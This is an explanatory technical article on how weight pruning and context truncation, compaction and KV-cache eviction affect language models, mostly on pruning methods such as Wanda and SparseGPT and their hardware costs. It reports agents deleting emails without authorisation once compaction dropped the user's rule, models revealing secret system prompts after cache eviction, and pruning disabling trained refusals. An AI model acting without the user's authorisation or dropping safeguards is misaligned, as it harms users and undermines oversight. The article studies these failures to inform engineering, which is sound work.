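# Effects of pruning and context truncation on language model behaviour

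## Weights, context and what is lost when either is cut

Pruning and context truncation can both make a large language model cheaper to run, and truncation also lets it keep running when its input grows too long. Pruning removes some of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or sets them to zero. Context truncation deletes part of the text the model is working from. After either cut, the model usually still writes fluently, so the damage is easy to miss. A pruned model may have lost an ability, or may no longer decline dangerous requests as it was trained to. A model with a truncated context may carry on with its task but break a rule that the user gave an hour earlier.

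### The fixed part and the changing part

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and produces another sequence. Running the model this way is called inference. The model is a stack of layers (or blocks), each of which multiplies lists of numbers by weight matrices. These matrices stay the same for every user and request.

The context is the sequence of tokens the model receives as input, and it differs from one request to the next. In a chat it normally holds a system prompt (instructions that the developer puts in front of every request), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents. The weights do not change during the conversation, so the earlier messages must be sent again with each request. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, calls the context a "working memory", as opposed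 to the training data.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both the input and the reply. Anthropic gives 1 million for its recent models and 200,000 for the others.

Attention is the step in which the tokens of the context influence one another. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, and the layer's weights turn that list into three more, called the query, the key and the value. To produce the next token, the model compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each token a score. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. For a whole sequence, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key.

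The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the serving software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache's size in bytes is 2 × b × L × H × d × n × p, where the 2 accounts for keys and values, b is the number of requests served together, L is the number of layers, H is the number of sets of keys and values per layer, d is the length of each vector, n is the number of tokens in the context, and p is the number of bytes per number. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) calculates this size for a model of about 70 billion weights, with 80 layers, 8 sets per layer and vectors of length 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes about a third of a megabyte, and a context of 128K tokens (131,072) takes 42.9 GB, compared with roughly 140 GB for the model's weights.

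### What 50% sparsity means

Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. Here is a matrix of eight weights, before and after a cut to 50% sparsity:

```
before:   0.8   -0.4    0.5   -0.9
          0.2    0.7   -0.1    0.05

after:    0.8    0      0.5   -0.9
          0      0.7    0      0
```

The cut removed the four weights with the smallest absolute values, a method called magnitude pruning. The matrix turned the input (1, 2, 1, 1) into (−0.4, 1.55) before the cut and (0.4, 1.4) after it. The second output changed little, but the first changed sign because one of the removed weights had been multiplied by the largest input. Many methods therefore first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which weights matter in practice.

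The sparsity in this example is unstructured, meaning the zeros may fall anywhere. Some graphics processors (GPUs) can compute faster with a stricter pattern, 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The pruned matrix above doesn't fit this pattern because its first row has only one zero. To make it fit, we would also have to set the 0.5 in the first row to zero, but we could keep the 0.2 in the second. Depth pruning is much coarser because it removes whole layers. After any of these cuts, an engineer may do a short training run, called healing, to try to restore lost abilities.

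A zero stored in the ordinary way takes up as much memory as any other number, and the chip multiplies by it all the same. The saving comes only with a storage format that leaves the zeros out and a kernel that skips them. (A kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip.)

### Why people cut

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once and fills the KV cache. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes prefill as limited by how fast the chip can calculate, and decode as limited by how fast it can fetch numbers from memory, because for a single request the chip has to load the weight matrices again for each token. Two reasons to prune are that fewer weights to fetch would mean faster output and that a smaller model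 fits into less memory.

Decode also reads the KV cache at every step, and with long contexts the cache can make up most of the data read. *MosaicKV* (2026) describes LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, serving eight requests of 128K tokens each. The cache takes 128 GB, eight times as much as the weights, and attention accounts for 84.7% of the time between output tokens. Pruning half the weights would save at most 8 GB of the combined 144 GB. Shortening the context or thinning the cache could help this workload far more.

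The most basic reason to shorten a context is to fit it into the model's window. Anthropic's service rejects any input longer than the window. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, well before the input reaches that limit, an effect called context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the hard limit from a smaller "effective context window", beyond which the model's reasoning is no longer good enough for the task.

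Agents reach these limits quickly. An agent is an application that pursues a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness (sometimes called a "scaffold") is the software around the model that runs those tools and decides what stays in the context. In the loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the harness sends the context to the model, runs any tools the reply calls for, appends the results and sends the longer context back, until a reply contains no tool request. One message from a user can set off dozens of rounds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run averages several hundred thousand tokens on two of their test suites.

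Many harnesses keep the full transcript on disk, but the model cannot take all of it in, and writing a fresh summary from the transcript at every step is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, at the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing the summary, and the writing would take about 26 minutes. Most deployed agents therefore summarise once, continue from that summary, and later summarise it in turn. Anything the first summary left out is missing from every later one, unless it enters the context again by another route.

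### One conversation, cut in three ways

Truncation deletes part of the context. Compaction replaces earlier context with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. KV cache eviction deletes the stored keys and values for some earlier tokens but leaves the text unchanged.

The difference is easiest to see in a single conversation, such as this one modelled on an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent opens several hundred emails, lists ten that look like advertising, and waits. When the user then types "continue", the context is nearly full and some of it has to be removed.

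| Cut | What the model works from at "continue" | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The latest emails and the list of ten | Gone, along with the user's first message |
| Compaction | A summary, for instance: "Clearing the inbox. Ten promotional emails found. Next: delete them." | Gone, unless the summary restates it |
| KV cache eviction | The full text, with keys and values missing for some of its tokens | Still in the transcript, but possibly out of attention's reach |

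Truncation is the most predictable of these cuts. OpenAI's developer reference, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *Conversations API*, offers a setting that drops items from the beginning of a conversation that is too long. By default, the request fails. People tend to state their rules at the start, so dropping the oldest text first is likely to remove them. When Wang and colleagues put a rule in the first message of each long conversation and kept only the five most recent turns, almost none of the rules survived.

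After compaction, the outcome depends on what the summary includes. Wang and colleagues ran the inbox task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. No session contained an unauthorised deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%), though 25 sessions are few to judge by. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with such deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had already redefined the task as deleting mail.

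Developers can often inspect a summary, and some can limit what it covers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the latest turns word for word and summarises only the older ones. The compacted item that OpenAI returns, however, is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether a rule was kept.

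Eviction is the hardest of the three to notice, because the transcript looks complete. An eviction policy, the procedure that picks which entries to keep, may discard most of the entries for one sentence and few of those for the next. Later tokens that attended to the lost sentence before eviction may still retain some information from it, but the model can no longer attend to it directly. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, using system prompts that contained an order not to reveal the instructions, followed by an ordinary directive about how to answer. With much of the cache gone, two small open models still followed the directive fairly well under most policies while reciting the prompt when asked for it. The policies that produced the worst leaks had kept far more entries for the directive than for the secrecy order. Eviction happens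 inside the inference software, however, and as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, developers who use a hosted model usually cannot access it, which leaves them in control of only the input text.

### Where refusals and rules are kept

A model that refuses to help with a weapon does so because its developer trained it to. That training changed the weights, so the model refuses in every deployment without a reminder in the context. A company that uses the model will have additional rules, such as no email to outside addresses or no purchases above $100. Unless the company trains the model further, these rules exist only as text. A rule of this kind that should hold for the rest of a session is a standing instruction.

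Pruning can damage trained refusals, while cutting the context can delete standing instructions. In tests on seven models, Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms that the models had mostly learned in training. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that refusals depend on a small share of the network, so damage to that share can disable them while leaving many other abilities intact. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes training that spreads safety behaviour over more of the network to make it less fragile.

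The division between weights and context is not absolute. Models learn in training to follow written rules, so pruning could weaken obedience to a rule that is still in the context. Chen's 6-point difference also suggests that the written rule had some effect even where training covered the same behaviour. Whether a rule survives truncation also depends on where it is kept. A system prompt that the harness resends with every request survives when the conversation is summarised. Pinning gives other standing instructions similar protection by storing them apart from the history and restoring them word for word after every cut.

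Three measures describe trained refusals. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is when a model declines harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed, including attempts worded to get around a refusal. Each can mislead on its own. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate and a perfect attack success rate, and a model so badly pruned that it produces gibberish has a low attack success rate without refusing anything.

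Single questions like these cannot show whether a standing instruction has survived a cut. Testing that requires a stateful task, in which later steps depend on facts, changes or rules from earlier ones. Most real work for agents is stateful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as "calling tools, modifying state, and adapting based on intermediate results" over many turns. Even on a stateful task, an agent may do well despite having lost a rule. Salle and colleagues observe that a coding agent's progress is stored in files, which the agent can reread after its context has shrunk. The agent cannot reread a rule that the user gave only in the conversation if that part has been cut.

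## Choosing which weights to remove

To prune a model, an engineer picks a target sparsity and a pattern for the zeros, scores each weight by its estimated importance, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Some methods then adjust the remaining weights to compensate, and a healing run (further training) may follow. Testing every possible selection is infeasible, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to remove half the weights from a matrix of only 100. Every score is therefore an approximation, and the methods differ mainly in what their scores take into account.

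### From Optimal Brain Damage to one-shot pruning

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined the saliency of a weight as the increase in error from deleting it. Training ends near a minimum of the error, where moving a weight in either direction makes the error larger. The second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, h, measures how quickly the error grows, so setting a weight w to zero should raise the error by about ½hw². A small weight can have a high saliency if the error is sensitive to it. Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits and had about 2,600 adjustable weights. The predictions held for roughly the first 800 deletions (30% of the weights) and then became too low, partly because the formula treats each deletion as independent of the others.

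Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped that assumption. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights. It also calculates how to change the remaining weights to compensate for a deletion. One of their tests used a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and further training could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. The drawback is the size of the Hessian. It has n² entries for n weights, which is 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion weights.

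Magnitude pruning needs no derivatives, and for a long time it worked well enough if the network was retrained afterwards. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy by alternating between pruning and retraining. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the weights before accuracy fell. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

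Few people who want to prune a large language model can afford to retrain it. One-shot methods avoid retraining by choosing all the weights to remove in a single pass. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that magnitude pruning failed badly when used this way. They measured perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a model predicts held-out text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, from 8.35 to about 43,000, while their own method, SparseGPT, left it at 8.21.

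### Scoring the same four weights

The example below explains most of that gap. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights for one output, and each weight in the row multiplies a different input. Suppose a row has four weights and we want 50% sparsity. An input's norm measures how large that input tends to be. To calculate it, we run calibration data through the model, square every value the input takes, add up the squares and take the square root.

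| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Input norm | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Magnitude score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wanda score | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The magnitude score is |w|, so magnitude pruning removes the second and fourth weights. Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced, multiplies |w| by the input norm:

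```
score of weight (i, j) = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖
```

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j. Wanda removes the first and third weights. It removes one of them, the largest weight in the row, because its input is almost always close to zero.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the output is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the deleted weights. Magnitude pruning causes a squared error of 1² + 0.6² = 1.36, while Wanda causes a squared error of 0.09² + 0.4², or about 0.17. Most of the difference comes from the second weight, which has a very large input.

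Sun and colleagues based their pruning method, Wanda, on a 2022 finding by Tim Dettmers and colleagues that, in language models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few features carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. (A feature is one position in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.) Setting these features to zero badly damages a model's predictions. Magnitude pruning ignores the size of these values, so it may delete many of the small weights that multiply them.

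Outliers of that size cannot be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning also raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, which has only 125 million weights, from 27.66 to 193, while SparseGPT raised it to 36.85. More ordinary differences between inputs may be enough to make magnitude pruning remove the wrong weights. The damage also varies between models. On LLaMA-65B, one of Meta's open models, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.90 after magnitude pruning and 4.57 after Wanda, compared with 3.56 before pruning.

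### Letting the surviving weights compensate

Wanda's score treats the inputs as uncorrelated. In practice many are correlated, so adjusting the remaining weights can partly compensate for deleting one. SparseGPT therefore chooses which weights in each layer to set to zero and adjusts the others to keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. This is the squared change in the layer's output, where W is the old weights, Ŵ the new ones and X the inputs from the calibration data.

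The relevant Hessian for one row is H = XXᵀ, leaving out a constant factor. Its diagonal entries are the squared input norms, and its other entries measure how far each pair of inputs varies together. If SparseGPT deletes weight number m, the smallest error it can achieve by adjusting the others is

```
ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm
```

and it achieves this by adding the following list of changes to the row:

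```
δ_m = −( w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm ) × (column m of H⁻¹)
```

Here ε_m is the score, δ_m is the update, and [H⁻¹]_mm is the m-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. Both formulas come from Optimal Brain Surgeon. Frantar and Alistarh apply them to the output of one layer instead of the error of the whole network, which keeps the Hessian H manageable. A layer with 4,096 inputs has a 4,096 by 4,096 Hessian, which is the same for every row of the layer's weight matrix.

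Suppose the third and fourth inputs in our example have a correlation of 0.8, which makes their shared entry in H equal to 1.6, while the other pairs stay uncorrelated. The third weight's entry on the diagonal of H⁻¹ is then 2.78, and deleting that weight adds an error of 0.4² / 2.78, or about 0.058, instead of 0.16. The update raises the fourth weight from 0.3 to 0.46. SparseGPT would still remove the first and third weights, as Wanda does, but the total error falls from 0.17 to about 0.07.

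With uncorrelated inputs, ε_m is the square of Wanda's score, so Wanda and SparseGPT rank the weights in a row identically. Sun and colleagues note this and compare the pair to two older methods. Wanda, like Optimal Brain Damage, ignores interactions between weights, while SparseGPT, like Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes them.

The formulas are still too slow to apply exactly, because each row loses different weights and would soon need its own inverse. Frantar and Alistarh instead move through the columns from left to right and update only the weights further right, which lets all rows use the same series of inverses. They choose the zeros for 128 columns at a time, so later choices take earlier updates into account. Weights near the right-hand edge have few weights to their right that can compensate for their removal. They kept the columns in their original order but note that any order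 would work, and *ROSE* (2026) proposes a reordered SparseGPT to improve accuracy. The original SparseGPT took about four hours to prune a model with 175 billion weights on a single GPU.

Updating the remaining weights after pruning matters more when more weights are removed. When Sun and colleagues added an update to Wanda on LLaMA-7B, it did not improve perplexity at 50% unstructured sparsity (7.26 without it, 7.32 with it). With the 2:4 pattern, it lowered perplexity slightly, from 11.53 to 10.89. At 70% sparsity, it lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, still far above the original model's 5.68. Computing Wanda's scores for this model took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's, not counting the pass over the calibration data that both need. Wanda without the update is therefore the easier choice at 50% sparsity, but at higher sparsity the update becomes hard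 to avoid.

### Per row, per layer or across the model

Besides choosing a score, we have to decide which weights to rank together, and this matters about as much as the score. If we remove 50% of the weights in each row, every output loses half its weights. If we remove 50% in each layer, one output might lose 80% and another 20%. If we use a single threshold for the whole model, some layers can end up much sparser than others.

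Sun and colleagues tested three scores with several groupings on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, leaving out SparseGPT's update so that only the selection differed. These are the resulting perplexities:

| Weights compared within | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 | 7.91 |
| Each output (row) | 13.41 | 7.26 | 7.41 |
| Each input (column) | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

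All three methods give the same result when weights are compared within a column. Those weights share an input, so multiplying them by its norm leaves their order unchanged, and every method ranks them by magnitude alone. Magnitude pruning does far better this way than in its usual form, because half of the weights applied to an outlier feature are always kept, however small they are. Much of the harm from magnitude pruning therefore comes from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size.

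Wanda works best when it compares weights within each row of a weight matrix, although this gives it less freedom than comparing them across the whole layer. Sun and colleagues found no advantage to comparing by row when they pruned image classifiers, and they don't fully explain the difference. Since the finding is about language models, anyone pruning another kind of network should test row-by-row comparison first.

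Wanda and SparseGPT have no natural way to compare weights in different layers. Their scores estimate the change in one layer's output, and the same change may matter much more in one layer than in another. Both papers use the same sparsity for every layer except the embedding and output layers, which they do not prune. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes the lack of comparison across layers as a limitation of most one-shot methods, because someone has to choose each layer's sparsity separately.

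Pruning every layer to the same sparsity is unlikely to be the best choice. Frantar and Alistarh pruned two thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and in BLOOM, another open model of about the same size, and varied which third they spared. In both models, the results were best when they spared the last third.

Using one threshold across the whole model requires a score based on the model's final error. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the score from Optimal Brain Damage. They estimate the second derivative of the error with respect to each weight from the average squared gradient, which Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores. The score is half that average times the square of the weight. It takes almost no extra computation and can be compared between layers, but only someone training the model has the gradients.

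### What the calibration data decides

Frantar and Alistarh calibrate on 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each passage is 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 262,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues use the same set. The pruning program runs the passages through the model one layer at a time. After pruning a layer, it recalculates the inputs to the next, so later scores reflect what the pruned model will produce.

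Wanda needs very little calibration text. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.66 using one passage and 7.26 using 128. SparseGPT's results worsened more with fewer passages, probably because it has to estimate how every pair of inputs varies together, while Wanda needs only one number per input.

These tests varied the amount of text but not its subject, and the scores depend on both. Suppose the second input in our example is large only when the model processes computer code, and the calibration text contains hardly any code. The input's measured norm might be 1 instead of 10. Wanda's score for the second weight would then be 0.1, so Wanda would remove the first and second weights. This would be a sensible choice for ordinary text, but on code, where the norm is 10, the squared error would be about 1.01, six times the error from the original selection.

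An engineer should calibrate on text that resembles the model's future work, including any rare tasks that matter. Web text is useful for research because calibrating on text from a benchmark can inflate the model's score on that benchmark. Frantar and Alistarh chose web text so that pruning would use no data from the tasks they later tested. In SparseGPT, the calibration data affects which weights are removed and also determines the new values of the remaining weights.

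### Comparing the patterns

The scores above apply to single weights, but we face the same decisions when removing larger pieces of the model. The four patterns below differ in how freely we can choose which weights to remove.

| Pattern | What we remove | How we can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Single weights anywhere | Score every weight and compare within a row, a layer or the model |
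| 2:4 | At least two of every four consecutive weights | Score every weight and compare within each group of four |
| Depth | Whole layers | Remove each layer in turn and measure the damage |
| Experts | Whole sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model | Measure how often each expert is used and how much it contributes |

Unstructured pruning gives the method the most freedom in choosing weights and usually does the least damage for a given sparsity, but the resulting zeros are the hardest to use for speeding up the model. The four-weight row in our example already satisfies 2:4, so the pattern would do no extra damage there. If three important weights fall in the same group of four, however, 2:4 forces one of them to be removed. A looser version, 4:8, requires four zeros in every eight consecutive weights. Those four zeros can be placed in 70 ways, compared with 36 under 2:4.

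The difference is clear in small models. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda and measured a perplexity of 6.42 with unstructured pruning, 7.97 with 4:8 and 11.02 with 2:4, up from 5.12 before pruning. All three pruned versions contain the same number of zeros. For LLaMA-2-70B, the figures were 3.98, 4.47 and 5.16, up from 3.12.

A pruned model should also be compared with a smaller unpruned one. LLaMA-65B at 50% unstructured sparsity has about as many non-zero weights as the unpruned LLaMA-30B, and it scored slightly higher on average across seven tasks (66.7% against 65.4%). With 2:4 sparsity it scored 62.8%, which is worse than the smaller model. Sun and colleagues report that this pattern generally holds for models they had not fine-tuned after pruning. An engineer considering 2:4 sparsity should therefore plan to fine-tune the pruned model or check whether a smaller model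 would do.

Another difficulty with 2:4 is that it fixes the sparsity at 50%. If this does too much damage, we have to leave some parts of the model dense (unpruned). Frantar and Alistarh did this layer by layer. Mozaffari (2026), in *Compression Trinity*, divides each matrix into tiles and uses training to learn which tiles should be dense and which should follow 2:4. This method, PATCH, can reach any overall sparsity from 0% to 50%.

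Depth pruning, which removes whole layers, makes the choice much simpler. Each layer of a language model adds its result to the numbers it received, so the model still runs when a layer is missing. In a model with 32 layers, measuring the damage from removing each one takes only 32 trials. But layers can depend on one another, so removing the two that are least harmful to remove individually may do more damage than removing a different pair. An entire layer is also likely to contain some weights worth keeping.

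The measure used to choose which weights to remove can get worse even as the network gets better at its task. Optimal Brain Damage describes an early example. Le Cun and colleagues saw from their saliency charts that they could remove the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit-recognition network, which halved its number of weights. The squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the network misread fewer of them. Perplexity can also move in the opposite direction from a language model's performance in use.

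Researchers often combine the removal of larger structures with further training. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a compressed Polish language model trained using distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses eight, removing 32 experts roughly halves the memory the layer needs. The amount of computation doesn't halve, because each token still passes through eight of the remaining experts.

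A simple way to choose which experts to remove is to count how often the router selects each one on the calibration data. A better score also includes the weight that the router gives to the expert's output and the size of that output. Both measures depend heavily on the calibration text. An expert that specialises in legal Portuguese may look useless on English web pages. If it is removed, the router sends legal Portuguese tokens to experts it had ranked lower. Unstructured pruning would instead keep some of the expert's weights.

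### Gains over Wanda and SparseGPT

Recent methods mostly keep the one-shot procedure and improve one part of it. Comparisons are fair only at equal sparsity and within the same paper. Even the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.12 in Sun and colleagues' tests and 5.47 in Jang and colleagues', so a small difference between two papers' results may come from the test procedure.

*F-WANDA* (2026) uses gradient information to vary the number of weights that each row loses. At 50% unstructured sparsity, it scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Wanda on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.4 points higher on the 13-billion-weight version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. Each figure comes from a single run, so random variation may account for some of the gain. The method takes about 2.4 times as long as Wanda. With 2:4 sparsity, every row must lose the same share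 of its weights, so the method becomes identical to Wanda.

Wanda++ extends Wanda with gradients that it calculates within one block of the model at a time. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that Wanda++ improves perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda and can prune a model with 7 billion weights in under ten minutes on one GPU.

Mozaffari's OPTIMA uses an existing method to choose which weights to remove and improves the update to the remaining weights. SparseGPT takes shortcuts in this update so that it can share its inverses, whereas OPTIMA solves directly for the best values. OPTIMA raises accuracy by up to 3.97% on tasks for which the model receives no examples. This is again a best case, but it suggests that SparseGPT's shortcuts lose some accuracy that can be recovered.

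Some refinements make almost no difference at moderate sparsity. *QK-Wanda* (2026) scores the query and key weights jointly, since attention always multiplies queries and keys. At 50% sparsity, its best variant averaged 74.74% on seven tasks, compared with 74.72% for Wanda and 74.75% for the unpruned model. At 80%, the best variant averaged 74.00% and Wanda 73.44%. The sparsity percentages probably apply only to the query and key weights, since removing 80% of a whole model's weights would do far more damage.

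The largest gains come from giving up the one-shot approach. Jang and colleagues' method, BEST, combines their score and model-wide threshold with gradual pruning during training. It removes weights quickly at first and more slowly later. By the middle of the pruning phase, sparsity has already reached 87.5% of its target, which leaves the second half for the most delicate deletions. Jang and colleagues compared it with one-shot methods on LLaMA-2-7B, both with and without retraining on the same training budget. These are the perplexities, from a starting point of 5.47:

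| Method | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 69.91 | 9,313 | about 14,000 |
| SparseGPT | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 |
| Wanda, then retraining | 8.06 | 15.61 | 21.87 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 |
| BEST | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 |

At 70% sparsity, retraining matters much more than the choice of score. Magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 44,000 without retraining, but with retraining it did slightly better than Wanda and SparseGPT. More careful scores, such as those used by Wanda and SparseGPT, therefore help mainly when retraining isn't possible, though this doesn't hold for every model. On a Qwen-3 model with 4 billion weights at 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning with retraining reached a perplexity of 24.94, much worse than SparseGPT's 18.95 and BEST's 14.90.

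BEST's perplexity is only 0.20 lower than the strongest retrained baseline's at 70% sparsity, but more than 5 lower at 95%. Even so, its perplexity of 13.48 is well over twice the original model's. The comparison also changes the score, threshold and schedule together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributes.

Gradual pruning isn't always a better use of a training budget than pruning all at once. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* describes a 2025 comparison, on image models and one small language model, in which a single cut worked better at low sparsity and repeated smaller cuts worked better at high sparsity. With a fixed retraining budget, the crossover came near 80% sparsity. The recommendation from that comparison was to make one large cut, followed by many small ones.

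## Turning zeros into speed on real hardware

Pruning a model to 50% sparsity usually does not make it run faster on a GPU. It runs faster only if the chip skips fetching the zeros from memory, multiplying by them, or both. Whether the chip can do this depends on where the zeros are and on the software that runs the model.

### Why a half-empty matrix runs no faster

The standard kernels are dense, meaning they treat every entry of a matrix alike. A dense kernel loads the weights in large rectangular tiles and feeds each tile to the GPU's tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. It does not check for zeros, because testing each weight separately would take longer than the multiplication it might save.

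A kernel that skips zeros needs the position of each remaining weight, because the position determines which input the weight multiplies. Compressed sparse row (CSR), a common format, lists each row's non-zero weights with their column numbers.

Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), the NVIDIA team behind 2:4 sparsity, explain that this causes two problems on a GPU. GPU memory delivers data in fixed-size blocks, and when the positions are irregular, the kernel uses only part of many blocks it fetches. The kernel also has to read a position before it can determine what to fetch next, which adds waiting time. Citing earlier experiments, they describe the speed benefit of unstructured pruning as negligible and sometimes negative, even at 95% sparsity.

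Removing larger structures avoids both problems. If we remove 8 of a model's 32 layers, the other 24 are ordinary dense layers that any kernel can run, and we eliminate a quarter of the layers' computation and a quarter of the KV cache. But it is hard to preserve accuracy this way. Mishra and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier that ran twice as fast but lost close to 1.5% of its accuracy after whole channels (groups of weights that each produce one feature map) were removed.

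### Fewer bytes or fewer multiplications

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, while memory traffic usually limits decode. We can estimate where the limit changes by counting operations per byte of weights read. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and each token requires two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. A chip processing n tokens at once therefore performs about n operations for each byte of weights it reads.

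NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read roughly 2 trillion bytes per second. It must process about 150 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. A 2,000-token prompt far exceeds that. Decoding for a single user, one token at a time, leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, and even a server that decodes for 64 users at once is limited mostly by memory speed. Mozaffari points out that arithmetic speed grew more than memory speed from the A100 to the newer H100, so the H100 needs even more tokens at a time.

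A weight format that takes fewer bytes speeds up decode, and a kernel that performs fewer multiplications speeds up prefill. A pruned model may get one speedup without the other. Neither reduces the time spent reading the KV cache.

### What it costs to store the positions

A dense matrix of 16-bit weights takes 16 bits per weight. If s is the sparsity, two simple sparse formats take the following:

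```
16-bit index for each non-zero:   (1 − s) × 32        bits per weight
one-bit mask for each position:   1 + (1 − s) × 16    bits per weight
```

In the first format, each remaining weight is stored with a 16-bit column number, which doubles the space it takes up. The second format stores a string of ones and zeros that marks which positions still hold a weight, followed by the weights. The figures below are in bits per weight and leave out small extras, such as the markers that show where each row starts.

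| Format | 25% sparsity | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 16-bit index | 24 | 16 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| One-bit mask | 13 | 9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

If each nonzero 16-bit weight is stored with a 16-bit index, a matrix at 50% sparsity takes as much memory as the dense one, and at lower sparsity it takes more. A mask with one bit per weight saves memory once sparsity passes 6.25%, and it takes less memory than the indices until sparsity reaches almost 94%. For a model with 7 billion weights at 50% sparsity, the mask reduces memory from 14 GB to about 7.9 GB.

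A 2:4 block keeps two of its four 16-bit weights. Each kept weight needs a two-bit code for its position, so the block takes 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits instead of 64. That is 9 bits per weight, the same as with a mask at the same sparsity. The advantage of 2:4 is that every block has the same size, so the chip can calculate where any weight is stored. With a mask, the kernel has to count the ones before a weight's position to find it. To keep the block size constant, the 2:4 format stores two values even when three or four of the weights are zero.

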